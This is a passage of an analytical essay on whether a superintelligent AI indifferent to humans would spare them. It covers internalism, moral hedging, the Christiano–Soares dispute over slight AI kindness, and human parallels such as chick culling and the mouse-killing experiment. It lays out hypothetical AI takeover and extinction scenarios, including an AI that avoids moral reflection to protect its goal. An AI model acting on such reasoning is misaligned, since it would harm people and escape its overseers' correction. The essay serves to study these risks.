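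Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't help. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could understand every argument against cruelty and still feel no reluctance to be cruel. They say only that when he calls cruelty wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because he isn't motivated to avoid it. Similarly, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that the announcement was insincere, but it wouldn't prevent the killing.

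Dung also notes that many internalists think other motives can outweigh the moral one. This is less of a problem when restraint takes few resources. If an AI's moral judgements moved it at all, even a very weak motive could matter more to it than a billionth of its resources. But it would need some moral motive, and the professor has none.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about claim 3. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also notes that we can break moral laws, unlike physical laws. An AI that could break them might do so, and the paper would have to explain why greater intelligence would prevent that.

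Even an AI that always did what was right might not leave people alive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers an AI that adopted an existing moral theory. A utilitarian AI, which aimed at the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that experienced pleasure more efficiently.

A Kantian AI would treat every being that can reason as an end and never merely as a means. It wouldn't kill or lie to humans, but Hendrycks points out that it might not care whether they flourished. An AI could also follow John Rawls, who asked what society people would choose if they didn't know their position in it. They would make sure that even the worst-off lived well. But hardly anyone who tries this exercise imagines being a cow, and an AI might leave out humans in the same way.

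Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse this conclusion and say extinction might not involve harming anyone. Most ordinary moral views condemn killing billions of people for a tiny gain, so they favor sparing humanity when that requires little sacrifice. Häggström's argument about the Milky Way shows that a small sacrifice doesn't secure the same result under a theory that adds up pleasure.

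### Learning a goal

Steve Petersen thinks a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allows. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he begins with how hard it is to define a paperclip. He asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the AI making them has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being used, the AI becomes much less dangerous.

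Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen calls the resulting puzzle Hume's dilemma. To learn that one version of a goal is better than another, the AI needs a standard, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. But people do seem to learn better goals. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, we think he has found a better goal, not just a different one. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, or how well someone's beliefs and aims fit together.

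Petersen accepts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to cause as much suffering as possible, so coherence alone doesn't make an agent kind. He therefore adds an argument about time, using Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. According to Street, such a man might have to hire thugs to drag him to a painful Tuesday operation, because he would change his mind when the day came. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to make plans its future selves will cooperate with. He also thinks a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning about its own goals could extend to everyone else's.

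The last step is the weakest. Day and night are useful categories even though no sharp line separates them. The Go machine could copy its goal exactly into every later version of itself and cooperate with anything that shared the goal, without ever asking what counted as itself. Humans wouldn't share the goal, so this cooperation wouldn't include them. Petersen's argument is more promising for an AI whose goal is vague and already refers to people, since working out the details might lead it to ask what people want.

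### Newer objections

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values shape its intelligence from the start. This may well be true of animals, but those values need not include concern for others. A spider uses its intelligence to meet its own needs, and being more intelligent probably wouldn't make it kinder to flies. Hendrycks thinks evolution is the problem, because competition among AIs would favour those that pursued their own interests with little regard for humans.

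Other objections come from experience with language models, which mostly behave nothing like paperclip maximisers. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) suggests from its results that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a model is asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and refuses for sensible moral reasons. The paper argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions.

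This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to destroy the world by misunderstanding a request. But Häggström's machine understands everything, so it might answer the tumour question just as well. The models also learned from human writing and then from training that rewards acceptable answers, so their good behaviour could come from that training rather than from intelligence.

A forum post called *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that any agent pursuing a goal has to rank some things above others, and so develops something like moral reasoning. The post concedes that the ranking may cover only the steps towards a final goal, which can stay fixed. The Go machine would rank electricity above chocolate, and would rank people by how much they helped it win.

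### One chance in a million

An AI might spare humans without being convinced that killing them is wrong. It might decide that even a tiny chance of doing wrong wasn't worth taking when sparing them would take so little effort, like the walker who went round the gouty toes in case Nagel was right.

Let k be the AI's credence that killing humans is objectively wrong. Let m be how much it would matter to the AI to avoid that wrong, if it is one, as a fraction of the value of everything else it could achieve. The AI's uncertainty then gives humans a weight w of k × m, and it should spare them when

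**k × m > c**

Suppose k is one in a million, c is one billionth, and avoiding the wrong matters as much to the AI as everything else combined, so m is 1. The left side is then a thousand times the right side. Even if m were only one hundredth, the AI should still spare everyone.

To avoid this conclusion with m at 1, an AI would need to be more than 99.9999999 per cent sure that killing people wasn't wrong. It is hard to see how it could be that sure about a question that has divided philosophers for centuries. Killing everyone is also very hard to undo, so an AI that expects to understand ethics better in a thousand years has a reason to spare people now and reconsider later.

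The argument depends on the AI losing little by restraining itself. For the impatient AI described earlier, a month's delay made c about 0.004, so k would have to be above 0.4 per cent even if m were 1. For an AI racing an equal rival, c was about 0.33, so it would have to think there was at least a one-in-three chance that killing people was wrong.

The main problem is m. The walker already wanted to do what reason requires, but an AI that wants only to win at Go has no such desire, so its m is zero and it has no reason to hedge, however large k is.

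Some moral realists answer this with a wager. They say that if there are no objective values, nothing matters, including winning at Go, so the AI loses nothing by acting as though objective values exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises this reasoning in *Against the normative realist's wager* (2022). He imagines a deal in which you get a hundred dollars if realism is true, but you, your family and other innocent people are burned alive if it is false. Someone who believed that nothing mattered without realism would accept. Most of us would refuse, because we would still care about our families in a world without objective values.

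The Go machine would still care about Go in such a world, so the wager fails. Carlsmith's example doesn't refute the less demanding form of hedging, which doesn't depend on the AI's other goals being worthless. An AI that already wants to do what is right, if anything is, can fully value everything else and still decide to give up a billionth of it.

The Go machine might think there was a small chance that fully understanding moral truths would motivate it to act on them, as internalism claims. But that motive would make it win fewer games, which is a loss by its present standards, so it would have a reason to avoid moral philosophy.

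Even an AI that wants to do right has to weigh moral wrongs against its other goals, and nothing determines how much weight to give each. If it treats killing everyone as about the worst possible wrong, and counts the worst possible wrong as equal to losing everything else it wants, m is close to 1. But suppose it uses a utilitarian morality and sets the moral value of filling one galaxy with Häggström's 10⁴⁵ happy beings equal to everything else it wants. If each human life counts about as much as one of theirs, eight billion lives are worth less than 10⁻³⁴ of that, and the hedge fails. Both scales seem possible, and whether people survive could depend on which one the AI uses.

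The AI might also give some credence to the view that it ought to kill humans, perhaps because of how they treat animals or because happier beings could replace them. If it thought this view exactly as likely as the opposite, and equally important, the two would cancel out. But with k at one in a million and m at 1, they would have to be almost exactly equal to change what the AI should do. Even if its credence in a duty to kill people was 0.99 in a million, it should still spare them, because the difference between the two credences would be ten times c.

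So a slight lean either way would probably decide the matter. Nearly every human culture condemns killing for no reason, which is some evidence that it is wrong. A superintelligence might dismiss this evidence because evolution would have given people that belief whether or not it was true, but it would then have no particular reason to believe the opposite. Hedging seems to favour humans, except under moral theories in which the main consideration is how much happiness the AI could create.

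Very little concern for morality would also be enough. If an AI thought there was a 50% chance that killing people was wrong, and cared about avoiding wrongs only a millionth as much as about everything else, k × m would be 500 times a billionth. Its designers would have to make it care a little about avoiding wrongs, but they wouldn't have to settle what morality is.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

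Elon Musk has suggested a different motive. In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News, he said he wanted to build an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. He compared humans to chimpanzees, which people could hunt to extinction but prefer to protect.

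This argument is stronger than it first sounds, because sparing humans would take only a small share of the AI's resources. Humans would just have to teach the AI more than it could learn by using that share for something else. Earth may have the only civilisation for millions of light years, and the AI might keep it for the same reason a scientist with plenty of space would keep a unique specimen.

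But the AI could use that share of resources to design new creatures, or to simulate thousands of civilisations with histories stranger than ours. If any of these interested it more than humans did, curiosity would give it a reason to replace us. A few people, or records of their brains, might also be enough to satisfy its curiosity about humans.

Curiosity doesn't require kindness either. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating and have bred them with legs growing where their antennae should be. An AI that wanted to understand humans might learn more by starting wars and plagues among them than by leaving them in peace. Musk would also have to make the AI curious. The Go machine would study humans only as long as it could learn something that might help it win.

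## Cows and a trillionth of resources: would an AI care slightly?

Intelligence may not make an AI care about humans, but an AI could still come to care about them a little by accident. Training might leave it with thousands of wants that nobody planned, and one of them might be for people to go on living. Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, in the comments beneath two of Soares's essays. One of these, *But why would the AI kill us?*, is about an AI with no concern for people at all. Soares told commenters several times that he hadn't tried to prove in the essay that AIs would lack this concern. Christiano thought he should have tried, because that question mattered much more than anything else in the essay.

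Soares's other essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, says that humans have selfish wants, such as vanilla ice cream, and generous ones, such as wanting aliens to enjoy whatever aliens enjoy. He would be happy with a future full of strange minds having strange kinds of fun, but he thinks the generous wants are as peculiar to humans as the taste for vanilla. People can wish an ant queen well without her ever caring about them. Christiano accepted this but objected to the impression the essay gave that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

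### A hundred dollars a year

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether weak beings that already exist get what they want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on them. He is asking only whether an AI would make a trivial effort for a weak species it happened to meet.

Humanity produces roughly $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year, so a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than this on all sorts of things, including the environment, fictional characters, and gods that hardly anyone still believes in. He is confident that humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources, or $100 million a year, on protecting what weak creatures want. (The ASPCA, an American animal charity, spends more than that by itself.)

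His argument that an AI might do the same has five steps:

1. Humans care a little about what weak creatures want, even creatures that can't help or hurt them.
2. Human preferences are a jumble, and a mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances of including a kind one.
3. Natural selection hardly acts against kindness this slight, so whether a mind has it depends on the quirks of how that mind formed.
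4. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, and they are more than a millionth kind.
5. It would therefore be strange to feel sure that AIs will be less than a trillionth kind, a million times less than we are.

People kill cows for food, which seems to count against Christiano's argument. He replies that we get something substantial from killing them and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Caring enough about cows to give up a millionth of our resources for them wouldn't stop us from killing them for beef, but it would stop us from killing them to gain a billionth. One reader objected that humans put much more effort into things animals would hate than into protecting them. That objection is serious if an AI wants something from humans as badly as we want meat, but less so if it would gain only a few extra atoms and a little sunlight.

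The second step depends on how rare kind preferences are. Suppose an AI has a million equally strong preferences, each with one chance in 100,000 of being kind, independently of the others. The chance that none is kind is about one in 22,000. But if each has only one chance in a billion, the chance that the AI has even one kind preference is about one in a thousand. The preferences also won't be independent if the same training produced them all. So having many preferences doesn't guarantee kindness, and Christiano needs the human example to show that kind preferences aren't extremely rare.

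The third step is easier to accept. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives away a trillionth of it loses five millionths of a cent, which won't affect how many children they have. In a later discussion, one reader argued that competition would still gradually eliminate such slight kindness over many generations of AIs building other AIs. Another replied that an AI that mostly wanted power in the long run could do whatever the competition required and be kind once it had won. That seems right unless the competition is so fierce that keeping people alive would make the AI fall behind, as in a race between two equal rivals.

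### Who drew the target?

Christiano expected people to accuse him of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn, paints a target around the hole and boasts about his aim. Critics would say that humans are proud of their kindness, so they may have picked out one of their own oddities and assumed that other minds will share it.

Christiano says the charge would be fair if someone predicted that AIs would like art because humans do, since we ask about art only because we happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it or be kind to it. We would ask that question whether or not humans were kind, so human kindness is unbiased evidence, though it is only one case.

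A single case can be strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks it nine times more likely that only one in a thousand intelligent species is kind than that half of them are. If the first species they look at is kind, and they had no reason to expect a kind one first, the odds become about 56 to 1 that half of intelligent species are kind.

This calculation assumes that the next mind is produced by the same process as the first. But humans evolved as social animals that raise helpless young, while an AI is a program that developers adjust until it scores well on its tasks. Christiano's case is strong for aliens, but for AIs he also has to argue that training is about as likely as evolution to produce a little kindness.

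Christiano responds to several reasons for doubting that AIs would be slightly kind, as humans are. People sometimes explain human kindness as a misfiring of our attachment to babies and relatives. He answers that training misfires too, and that developers select AIs for doing what people like and for seeming kind. Others say the genome is too small to hold precise instructions, so evolution could only produce a crude, general niceness. He replies that humans can tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, and still care a little about weak strangers. A third argument is that developers have no idea how to give an AI good values. But evolution produced kind humans without aiming to, so he thinks this lack of know-how doesn't rule out kind AIs.

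Soares summed up the argument as he understood it. Having seen one kind species, we might start with about a 50 per cent chance that the next mind will be kind. Pointing to peculiarities of human history might lower this to 10 per cent, but it shouldn't lower it to 0.1 per cent.

### Ten accidents

Yudkowsky thinks AIs have almost no chance of being kind, because human kindness depended on a peculiar history. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents that made people kind. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them or of kinship. They tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Later they came to believe in religions and objective morality. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to mean that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind, because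 they would have had different accidents, and that AIs have practically none.

Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If a species tossed a coin for each of the ten accidents, and each head made it a bit kinder, only one species in 1,024 would get ten tails and have no kindness. If kindness depended on a single toss, half of all species would have none. So the more separate causes kindness has, the less likely humans are to be unusual in having any.

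If kindness needs all ten accidents together, the result reverses, and only one species in 1,024 would toss ten heads and be kind. Christiano says the items on Yudkowsky's list don't look like parts of a rare combination, since each seems able to add some kindness without the others. This is plausible, because imagining yourself in another person's place can make you gentler with them even if you have never traded favours.

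But these ten coin tosses wouldn't be independent for an AI. It has no relatives, neighbours or evolutionary past, so it could miss most of the list at once. Christiano answers that AIs have their own list. They learn by closely imitating humans, who are known to be kind. During training, being kind to people is a very good way to succeed, and the people around them strongly expect them to appear kind. He can imagine AIs making the same argument in reverse and finding it absurd that evolved creatures could be kind.

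Yudkowsky expects influences like these to produce something that only resembles kindness during training. Evolution favoured people who ate nourishing food and had children, and their descendants eat ice cream and use condoms. Similarly, an AI that learned to please people in training might later find something it liked better than pleased people. Christiano agrees that this could happen. But human kindness survived the move from small bands to modern cities, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky is so sure that an AI's wouldn't survive a similar change. He says that a near-zero chance of it surviving "seems like a joke", though he could accept a chance of 50 per cent or somewhat lower.

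After this, one reader raised his estimate of the chance that aliens would be kind to somewhat above 5 per cent, but he still didn't expect AIs to be kind. An AI might behave kindly, and researchers might even find an accurate understanding of kindness inside it, without the AI valuing kindness.

### Training that doesn't stop

Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still too dim to work out when being nice would benefit them, so a general inclination to be nice served them well enough. If evolution had kept shaping people after they became clever, it might eventually have replaced that inclination with calculation. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, so training might do the same to any inclination the AI has to be nice.

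Whether training makes an AI less kind depends on what developers train it to do. Suppose an AI negotiates contracts, and developers reward it for the price it gets. Any concession it makes out of sympathy lowers its score, so training will tend to make it less sympathetic. If an AI answers medical questions instead, kindness probably won't lower its score and may raise it. Christiano thinks the argument that training removes kindness works only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. He accepts that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap.

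Even then, training might not remove a very slight kindness. A preference with a billionth of the weight of all the AI's other preferences combined would hardly ever change what it did in a negotiation, so training would have almost nothing to punish or reward. Training could therefore leave such a preference in place if it arose, but wouldn't cause it to arise, so this argument doesn't strongly support either side.

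Others have drawn firmer conclusions. One commenter suggested that humans became kind to outsiders because they evolved among others they had to cooperate with, so training AIs in groups that reward cooperation might be enough to make them kind too. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* predicts that a superintelligence would by default be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents new techniques. It opens with an imaginary optimist who objects, much as Christiano does, that humans and language models are evidence against this.

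### Pseudokindness

Soares had a different kind of objection. He conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak beings "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would hit on the right way. He also renamed the trait "pseudokindness", because he thought the ordinary word had too many pleasant associations.

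An AI that wanted to give people what they want could go by what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Yudkowsky calls the last of these coherent extrapolated volition. Soares asks what an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do about the baby growing up, since a baby hasn't asked to become an adult. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out what we would consider the right answer, but doubts that this is the answer it would care about.

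The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are devoted to ants. In one version, the humans help the ants with their immediate tasks but never develop themselves. They have no theory of infectious disease, so they don't know what to do when a terrible one strikes. These humans do everything the ants need from day to day, but Conitzer thinks they could have helped more.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gives a longer list of ways slight care could go wrong, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*

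| What the AI wants | What could happen | Are people still alive? |
|---|---|---|
| To grant any human wish, on a small budget | Somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed | No |
| To grant wishes to people it keeps apart | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives | Yes |
| To satisfy every preference people seem to have | People get cruelty and revenge as well as love | Yes |
| To govern by the values of the 2020s | People can't outgrow those values, even after tens of thousands of years | Yes |
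| To help all living things about equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Perhaps not |
| To keep people as uploads and leave them alone | The first upload to master the system rules it until the stars die | Only as uploads |

The page offers these as examples, not predictions. They are good evidence that slight care could lead to a miserable future, but weaker evidence that it would lead to everyone's death, because people survive in some form in most of them.

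Christiano made a similar point about helpers, arguing that ordinary people try something else when they find that the creatures they're trying to help hate it. A few strict utilitarians might press on with a plan that the creatures considered as bad as murder, but he thinks most people would ask first, learn that the creatures didn't want to die, and leave them alive. He called it "really misleading" to suggest that only a very rare and exact kind of caring about people would avoid killing them.

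Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. The humans can talk to these creatures and have no reason to kill them. One creature hopes that the humans, who seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, will leave its species a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will insist on remaking their society in a way that is as bad as being murdered. Christiano thinks the first creature's guess is better, because people who try to respect someone's wishes usually respect their independence too.

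Soares answered that the creatures might never object. Their wishes wouldn't be fully consistent, so they could agree to each change and end up in a state they would have hated at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who get the power to commit themselves permanently. Humans who gave such creatures power before wisdom could easily wreck them while granting every request.

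A commenter asked why the humans couldn't leave the creatures alone. Anyone worried about spoiling the creatures could refuse to give them power. Vladimir Nesov suggested something similar as a first approximation to pseudokindness, in which the AI sets some resources aside for people and lets them carry on without interference. This is simple to describe, and it doesn't require the AI to know what humans would want after ten thousand years of thought. But an AI trained to be helpful might not think of leaving people alone as helping them.

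Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a badly designed AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. The argument was that caring about existing creatures might be a common result when a mind's wants form more or less at random, and he thought it supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. He didn't know what he would finally conclude. He also accepted that telling people everyone would die, without mentioning that an AI might store their minds and run them later, could mislead them.

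Two years later, the book's supporting material was no more optimistic. A central point of *Resources for Chapter 5* is that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

### Five dollars for the fish

Christiano's argument starts from the claim that humans are slightly kind to the weak, which Soares questions. Soares says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help fish eventually rise to a higher kind of life and learn the meaning of friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship before granting its wishes.

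He concludes that a cause can lose out to competing uses of resources even when it needs very few. An AI could easily spare a trillionth of its resources for people as they are, and still use that trillionth on something very similar that it liked more. A better substitute can reduce the weight w to zero even in an AI that is fond of humans.

Soares sees the same tendency in people who love nature. If they could do anything, they might preserve the environment but end the suffering of wild animals, which would change that environment deeply. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that people might at least want insect larvae to use an anaesthetic before chewing through living flesh. An AI's wish to preserve humans could get mixed up with its other wishes, as people's wish to preserve nature does, and the page predicts that the AI would want to make some edits to them.

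The same page acknowledges that people pick up stray concerns very easily. Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a story about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest, and according to the page, there is a decent chance that some reader of the story will carry forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. It says this tendency is probably a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past, and that AIs are unlikely to share it.

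People don't always want to change those they love, though. One reader of the exchange pointed out that people who love dogs might happily make them more obedient or less messy, but that hardly anyone with godlike power would take a friend apart and rebuild him in a more pleasing form. The reader expected an AI to care about humans the way people care about dogs. People learned to treat each other well over thousands of years in which those who were treated badly could complain and often make others listen. Humans couldn't push back against a superintelligence in that way.

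### Better beings than us

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, doubted that kindness to existing beings would survive long reflection. He guessed that he would end up giving no special consideration to those who merely happened to be alive in 2022. He might instead prefer minds that could have existed and seemed more worth caring about. An AI with some affection for humans might similarly come to prefer an idealised human. He speculated that for a language model, this might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

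Christiano took him to be predicting that people who thought for long enough would destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better. Christiano didn't believe humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness like this, and thought most people would also find it hard to believe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered it implausible too. After reflection, he might be willing to switch off spare copies of himself to free resources for something better, but partly because he would agree to it. He thought he would still want to keep alive anyone who didn't want to die.

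Habryka said they had missed his point. He compared them to someone from long ago who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people don't feel harsh about this, because they have come to think "gods" was the wrong idea. He expects that "weak", "existing" and "preference" may also turn out to be confused ideas, and that different minds would replace them with very different ones.

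The comparison isn't very close. People stopped making sacrifices to the gods because they decided the gods didn't exist, whereas an AI that learned everything about humans would still know that humans exist. It might discover that they don't have clear preferences, as Habryka suspects is true of rats, but someone with muddled preferences can still very much want not to die. His argument is stronger against the idea that existing beings deserve special treatment, since many thoughtful people already reject that idea when comparing people alive now with people who could live later.

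Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind, because no agent willingly goes through a process that will horrify it. Habryka replied that the process would horrify us but not the AI, just as he is horrified by the reasoning that has led some people to care only about pleasure and pain.

Humans could also disappear more gently. One commenter likes chickens and would spend much of his own money to end factory farming. But a future without chickens wouldn't trouble him, and he doesn't think adding some would improve a perfect world. An AI that felt this way about humans might let everyone now alive live out their lives in comfort, but see no reason for there to be more of us.

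### Facts and definitions

Parts of this dispute are factual. Christiano and Soares disagree about how humans with plenty of resources would treat a weaker species, and people's treatment of animals and of weaker peoples is some evidence. Whether training makes an AI care slightly is also a factual question, although evidence from today's AIs can't settle it for a much more powerful one. Habryka's prediction is factual too, but it is very hard to test because nobody has ever thought for a million years with the power to rewrite their own mind.

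Other parts are about what words mean. Suppose an AI leaves eight billion people alive but makes them all calmer and more agreeable, and they thank it afterwards. Two people who agreed on every detail of this could still disagree about whether the AI had respected anyone's preferences, or whether the original people had survived, and more evidence about AIs wouldn't settle it.

Soares and Christiano disagree about how precisely an AI would have to care about people, partly because they often seem to have different aims in mind. Few kinds of care would give people a wonderful future, but many more would keep them alive. The amount of care also matters. Christiano agreed that an AI devoting a trillionth of its resources to people might only store their minds and run them later, but he didn't think anyone would have to die if it devoted a billionth.

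A later essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, distinguishes human survival from human control. It suggests that AIs that slightly value human welfare might keep humanity alive but leave it only a tiny part of the universe. Soares would consider this a disaster, because he cares most about filling the universe with love and fun. A commenter told him that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares replied that many people do say this, but he thought they would decide on reflection that they were mistaken.

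## Chicks, mice and protected peoples: what humans do when restraint is cheap

Christiano's argument depends on humans being a little kind to creatures that can't help or hurt them. People decide how to treat such creatures all the time, and in some cases someone has measured how much they would have to give up to avoid harming them. We can use these decisions to test Christiano's claim about humans and to get some idea of what stops people from avoiding harms they could easily avoid, though the decisions don't show what an AI would want.

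### A cent an egg

The egg industry has no use for male chicks. They can't lay eggs, and raising them for meat loses money because breeders have developed different chickens for eggs and for meat. According to AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU*, hatcheries incubate the eggs for 21 days, pay trained workers to sort the chicks by sex, and then suffocate the males or grind them up. They kill billions of chicks a year this way, and animal welfare groups usually put the number at about 7 billion.

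A hatchery can instead use one of several methods, known as in-ovo sexing, to identify male embryos in the egg, then remove them before they hatch.

| Company | How the machine tells the sex | Day of incubation |
|---|---|---|
| AAT | It shines light through the shell to see the colour of the embryo's feathers, which works only for brown eggs | 11 to 13 |
| Orbem | It takes an MRI scan, and an AI looks for differences in the organs | 11 or 12 |
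| HatchTech | It draws a drop of fluid from the egg and tests the DNA | 9 |
| Omegga | It scans the eggs repeatedly inside the incubator for signs such as early differences in the blood | 6 |

Jennifer Volz of Orbem says sexing adds about a cent to the retail price of an egg. A hen lays roughly 440 eggs in the 18 months that a European farm typically keeps her, and on average one male hatches for every hen. So shoppers would pay about $4.40 extra for each chick that a hatchery didn't kill. Someone who ate 200 eggs a year would pay about $2 extra a year.

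That is cheap, but it is much more than the one part in a million in Christiano's argument, so a society that cared about chicks at his level could still kill every male. If the person spends $40,000 a year, $2 is 50 millionths of it. A cent on each of the roughly 1.7 trillion eggs that hens lay worldwide each year would come to about $17 billion, or roughly 150 millionths of world economic output.

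Many hatcheries have stopped anyway. *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026), by the non-profit Innovate Animal Ag, asked the makers of the machines how many hens they had sexed and calculated the share of each laying flock that came from sexed eggs by 1 June 2026.

| Place | Law or agreement | Share of hens from sexed eggs |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans in some countries | 40% (34% in April 2025) |
| Switzerland | No ban, but the whole industry agreed to switch | 85 to 100% |
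| Norway | No ban, but the industry will end the killing by July 2027 | 52% |
| United States | No ban | Under 1% |
| Brazil | No ban | Under 1% |

Germany and France ban killing male chicks, Austria restricts it, and Italy's ban takes effect in January 2027. The Dutch industry is phasing it out under a plan agreed with the government and animal-welfare groups. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands have about 51 per cent of the EU's people. Innovate Animal Ag forecasts that about the same share of the EU's hens will come from sexed eggs by July 2028, so it evidently expects few hatcheries elsewhere in the EU to switch by choice. The European Commission says it will propose a law by the end of 2026 that would probably end the practice across the EU.

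AAT's chief executive, Jörg Hurlin, points out that even with a ban on killing male chicks, Italian farmers will still be able to buy day-old hens from countries where hatcheries kill the males, though he doesn't know whether farmers will do so.

Switzerland and Norway managed without a ban, partly because few people had to agree. Each country needs only two machines to sex all its laying hens. The owner of Norway's largest hatchery also hoped the investment would make Norwegian eggs more competitive, so kindness wasn't the only motive.

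In the United States, over 4 per cent of the flock belongs to producers who have promised to switch. They mostly sell expensive eggs to customers who care about animals, and one of them, NestFresh, pays for the sexing without raising its prices. But Hurlin says the large retailers tell him that the idea is nice, "but we are not willing to pay any extra". An official at United Egg Producers, whose members produce 90 per cent of American eggs, says it is hard to get shoppers to pay for solving a problem that most of them don't know exists.

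Many of these shoppers might pay the extra cent if a hatchery worker stood next to the eggs and asked them whether to kill a chick, but nobody asks them. A superintelligence would know what its plans would do to people, so it wouldn't kill them without realizing it. But knowing isn't enough, since the retailers know about the chicks and still sell the eggs. A superintelligence would also have to care about people to spare them.

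Robert Yaman, who runs Innovate Animal Ag, expects the rest of the industry to adopt the machines when they become cheaper than sorting chicks by hand. At that point c would be negative, and hatcheries would stop killing chicks even if they didn't care about the birds.

The machines have removed about 281 million male embryos since 2021. People who disliked killing male chicks found a way to keep them from hatching, rather than raising them.

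### Ten euros or a mouse

Egg prices depend on the combined wishes of shoppers, farmers and supermarkets. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tried to measure what individuals would do when a single animal's life depended on them. Each participant read that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care", according to the instructions quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013). The mouse was young and healthy, with a life expectancy of about two years. If the participant chose Quiz A, the mouse lived and the participant earned only the 20 euros for taking part. Choosing Quiz B earned the participant another 10 euros, and the experimenters killed the mouse.

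Participants in Falk and Szech's experiment first saw a video of mice slowly suffocating in gas. The mice they could spare were left over from animal experiments, and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them all. Falk and Szech bought the mice that participants spared and looked after them.

Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. Falk and Szech then let other participants trade. A seller who had a mouse could bargain with a buyer over how to split 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse died. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 72 per cent of these sellers let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 per cent did.

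Just over half of the people who decided alone gave up 10 euros to save a mouse they would never see again. That is a lot of money for one mouse. For a student who will earn 2 million euros over a lifetime, it is five millionths of the total, and nobody could give up that share for each of the billions of mice in the world. In a version with a range of prices, 27.1 per cent refused to kill the mouse even for 50 euros, according to a passage quoted in *Markets Tempt*.

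Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken moral values, but their comparison varied the number of rounds as well as the market setting. The people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds. If markets do weaken moral values, it would matter a good deal for a future with many competing AIs, since each might agree to a bargain that lets humans die even if it would have refused to let them die when deciding alone.

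*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports an experiment with 604 people in Zurich that separated the two changes. The victim was a leprosy patient in India instead of a mouse. Participants could take some or all of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters wouldn't donate the 60 francs that paid for an operation. Some decided alone and some bargained with a partner, and half of each group did so once and half ten times. The table gives the share willing to forgo the donation for 10 francs or less, using each person's lowest price when there were ten rounds.

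| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, while bargaining had no significant effect. Bartling and colleagues claim only that neither experiment shows that markets corrupt people, not that markets never do. The mouse experiment is therefore weak evidence for the popular idea that people behave worse when they can share the blame.

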